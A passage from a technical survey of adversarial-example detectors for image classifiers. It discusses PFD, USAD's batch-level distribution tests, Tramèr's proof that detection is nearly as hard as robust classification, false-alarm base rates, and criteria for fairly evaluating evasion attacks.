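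**PFD** avoids the problem by learning from forged attacks. Wang and colleagues first collect the perturbations from 1,000 images made with the fast gradient sign method and calculate their mean and covariance. For each training batch, they randomly shift the mean and covariance and sample new noise from the resulting distribution. They keep the noise only where the image has both an important object and a sharp edge, add it to half of the benign images, and train a network to distinguish the noisy images from the unaltered ones.

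The detector never trains on a real attack by a generator, but Wang and colleagues chose the masks used in its training because such attacks concentrate their changes in salient, detailed areas. Without the edge part of the mask, the AUC for the two diffusion attacks fell to between 0.52 and 0.56.

With an AUC of 0.92, PFD can still miss many of these images. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with equal spread, PFD would catch about 64 percent of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and about 14 percent at 0.1 percent.

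Detection speed also matters. EPS-AD took 397 seconds to check 100 ImageNet images, while PFD took about 5 seconds. At its measured rate, EPS-AD would need 46 days to check a million images on the same hardware.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker with full access to it. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the detector's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. But the attack added the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weight, and a weighted sum like this can waste most of the perturbation on one goal. *USAD* attacked PFD with an adapted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and PFD detected none of the images.

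### Testing a batch instead of an image

*USAD* tests whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same distribution as a reference set of benign ones, rather than judging single images. Earlier tests of this kind, including the one Carlini and Wagner examined, mostly used MMD, which compares averages. *USAD* argues that attacks often change the spread of the features more than their average, and it measures the change in spread in two ways.

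The first statistic, variance discrepancy, uses the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. With a kernel that gives 1 for identical features and nearly 0 for very different ones, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. The statistic is

(V of the reference set − V of the batch)².

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.8 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and the statistic is the square of their difference, 0.04. Squaring makes the statistic rise whether the batch's features are unusually similar or unusually varied. None of the single-image scores above is two-sided in this way.

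For the second statistic, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the image's features vary together. Adversarial images often lie near a class boundary, so their features should respond differently to noise. USAD compares these responses between the two sets. It then combines both statistics with a formula like the squared Mahalanobis distance, so that overlapping evidence is not counted twice.

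To set the threshold, the program pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95 percent of the random ones. When a batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set, this limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent for the batch as a whole, not for each image.

On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of 10 PGD images at a budget of 4/255, while the best competing detector caught 75 percent. An adaptive version of PGD cut USAD's detection rate to 82 percent for batches of 10, but USAD still detected every batch of 30. This attack did not weight its two objectives, so a better one may exist. The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack that defeated PFD was stronger, and USAD caught only 45 percent of its batches, even though each contained 50 images, all adversarial.

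The main experiments also covered AutoAttack, BIM and the fast gradient sign method, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did not include attacks that imitate benign features or use image generators.

Mixing adversarial images with benign ones weakens the test quickly. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm, for PGD at a budget of 8/255 with a reference set of 100 images:

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
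|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 6.1% | 6.7% |

When 1 percent of the images in a batch are adversarial, the test flags the batch only slightly more often than it flags a clean one. In theory, if the adversarial share halves, the test needs about four times as many images to be equally reliable. Enlarging only the batch eventually stops helping because the reference set is still small.

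A harmless change in the incoming images can also cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the two statistics wrongly flagged 7.8 and 9.8 percent of batches at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent. When the threshold was set on CIFAR-10.1 instead, for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the statistics still caught more than 99 percent of PGD batches, so a defender who expects such changes can allow for them, at least against an ordinary attack.

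### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting that an image is adversarial is nearly as hard as working out its correct label, although detection seems easier.

The proof treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. The system is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image z, it works as follows:

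1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker produces z by changing x by at most ε/2. Every image in the search is within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The original system is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any of these images that it accepts. The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it.

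For example, an attacker changes a single pixel from 100 to 104, and a system that is robust at a distance of 8 rejects the result. The new classifier then searches from 100 to 108. All these values are within 8 of the original, so none of them can get a wrong label, and the system accepts at least the original value of 100.

The search is trivial for one pixel, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and no known method can reliably search a space that large. The new classifier therefore exists but is far too slow to use. The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it, and this detector is robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

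Readers can use the theorem to check a strong detection claim. If a detector is 90 percent robust at 8/255, it can be turned into a classifier that is 90 percent robust at 4/255, without any extra training data. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr lists at 4/255 reached 79 percent. The classifier built from the detector would be slow, but nobody knew how to use extra computing time to gain this kind of robustness, and the evidence suggested that a lack of data was the real obstacle.

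Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. To estimate how often each one fails, he added its false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This overstates the failures, since one image can count twice, so the implied accuracy is a minimum. Several of the detectors are familiar:

| Detector | Data and distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best known classifier there |
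|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test by Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Either the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough or, much more likely, they would fail against a better attack. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

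The last row shows that a detector can pass the check and still be evaded. The noise test by Roth and colleagues passes because it implies nothing implausible, but the logit-mimicry attack by Hosseini and colleagues evaded it almost completely at the same perturbation budget.

EPS-AD has an AUC of nearly 1 at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. If that held for all attacks, it would fail the check, because it would imply a classifier that loses almost no accuracy at 2/255, where the best result Tramèr lists is 85 percent. The AUC is plausible for the particular attacks tested.

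The theorem does not rule out good detectors, since a robust classifier may be possible, as human vision suggests. Under the theorem, a detector can withstand twice the perturbation that a classifier can. The theorem concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector may still stop attackers who don't know it is there. The proof assumes a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the size of the altered area, does not obey it. The theorem also does not apply directly to USAD, which judges a batch of images instead of labelling or rejecting each one.

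### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the earlier example, a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. If its detector catches 95 percent of them at a false positive rate of 5 percent, it raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,900 benign images, which adds 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 527 is real.

A better detection rate would hardly change this, because the detector misses only five adversarial images. The false positive rate matters far more. It would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, or one benign image in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be real.

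Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector achieves that. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 benign images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence limit, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on the service above.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first detector, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain. It would only have to check the images the first detector flagged, so even a detector as slow as EPS-AD could finish in about 55 hours. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because both detectors may flag the same unusual photograph.

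Batch testing is most useful when attacks come in bursts, but it doesn't avoid the problem either. If the service divides its images into 1,000 batches of 1,000 and the 100 adversarial images are spread evenly, no batch contains more than one or so, and USAD would miss them. If all 100 arrive in the same batch, they make up 10 percent of it, and at the rates in the table USAD would probably flag that batch. But at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it would also flag about 50 benign batches, or 50,000 images.

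### What a fair test of evasion needs

The same problems affect papers that claim to evade detection. A fair test needs at least the following:

- It includes detectors from several families, such as one that compares predictions before and after a change, one that measures distances between features, one that examines pixels or spectra, and one based on a diffusion model. An attack can easily evade one family and stand out to another, as Diff-PGD does with EPS-AD and PFD.
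- It fixes the false positive rate in advance, using benign images that the detector has not trained on and that went through the same resizing and compression as the adversarial ones. A rate well below 5 percent belongs in the results too.
- It lets the defender retrain the detector on examples of the new attack and then tests it on fresh ones. If the attacker adapts again afterwards, the paper reports both rounds, because the order of moves can decide the outcome.
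- It rejects scores that are suspiciously low as well as those that are too high.
- It compares the new attack with ordinary ones at the same success rate. Otherwise a weak detector can make any attack look stealthy.
- It counts a success only when the same image fools the model and passes the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues call this the attack success rate at N, where N is the detector's false positive rate in percent.

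The last rule can reverse a ranking, because images that fail to fool the model are often the easiest to get past a detector. Suppose two attacks each alter 1,000 images. The first fools the model with 500 of them. The detector accepts 200 of these and all 500 failures, so the evasion rate is 70 percent. The second attack fools the model with 950 images, and the detector accepts 560 of these and 40 of the 50 failures. Its evasion rate is 60 percent, but it gets 560 working adversarial images past the detector, compared with 200 for the first attack.
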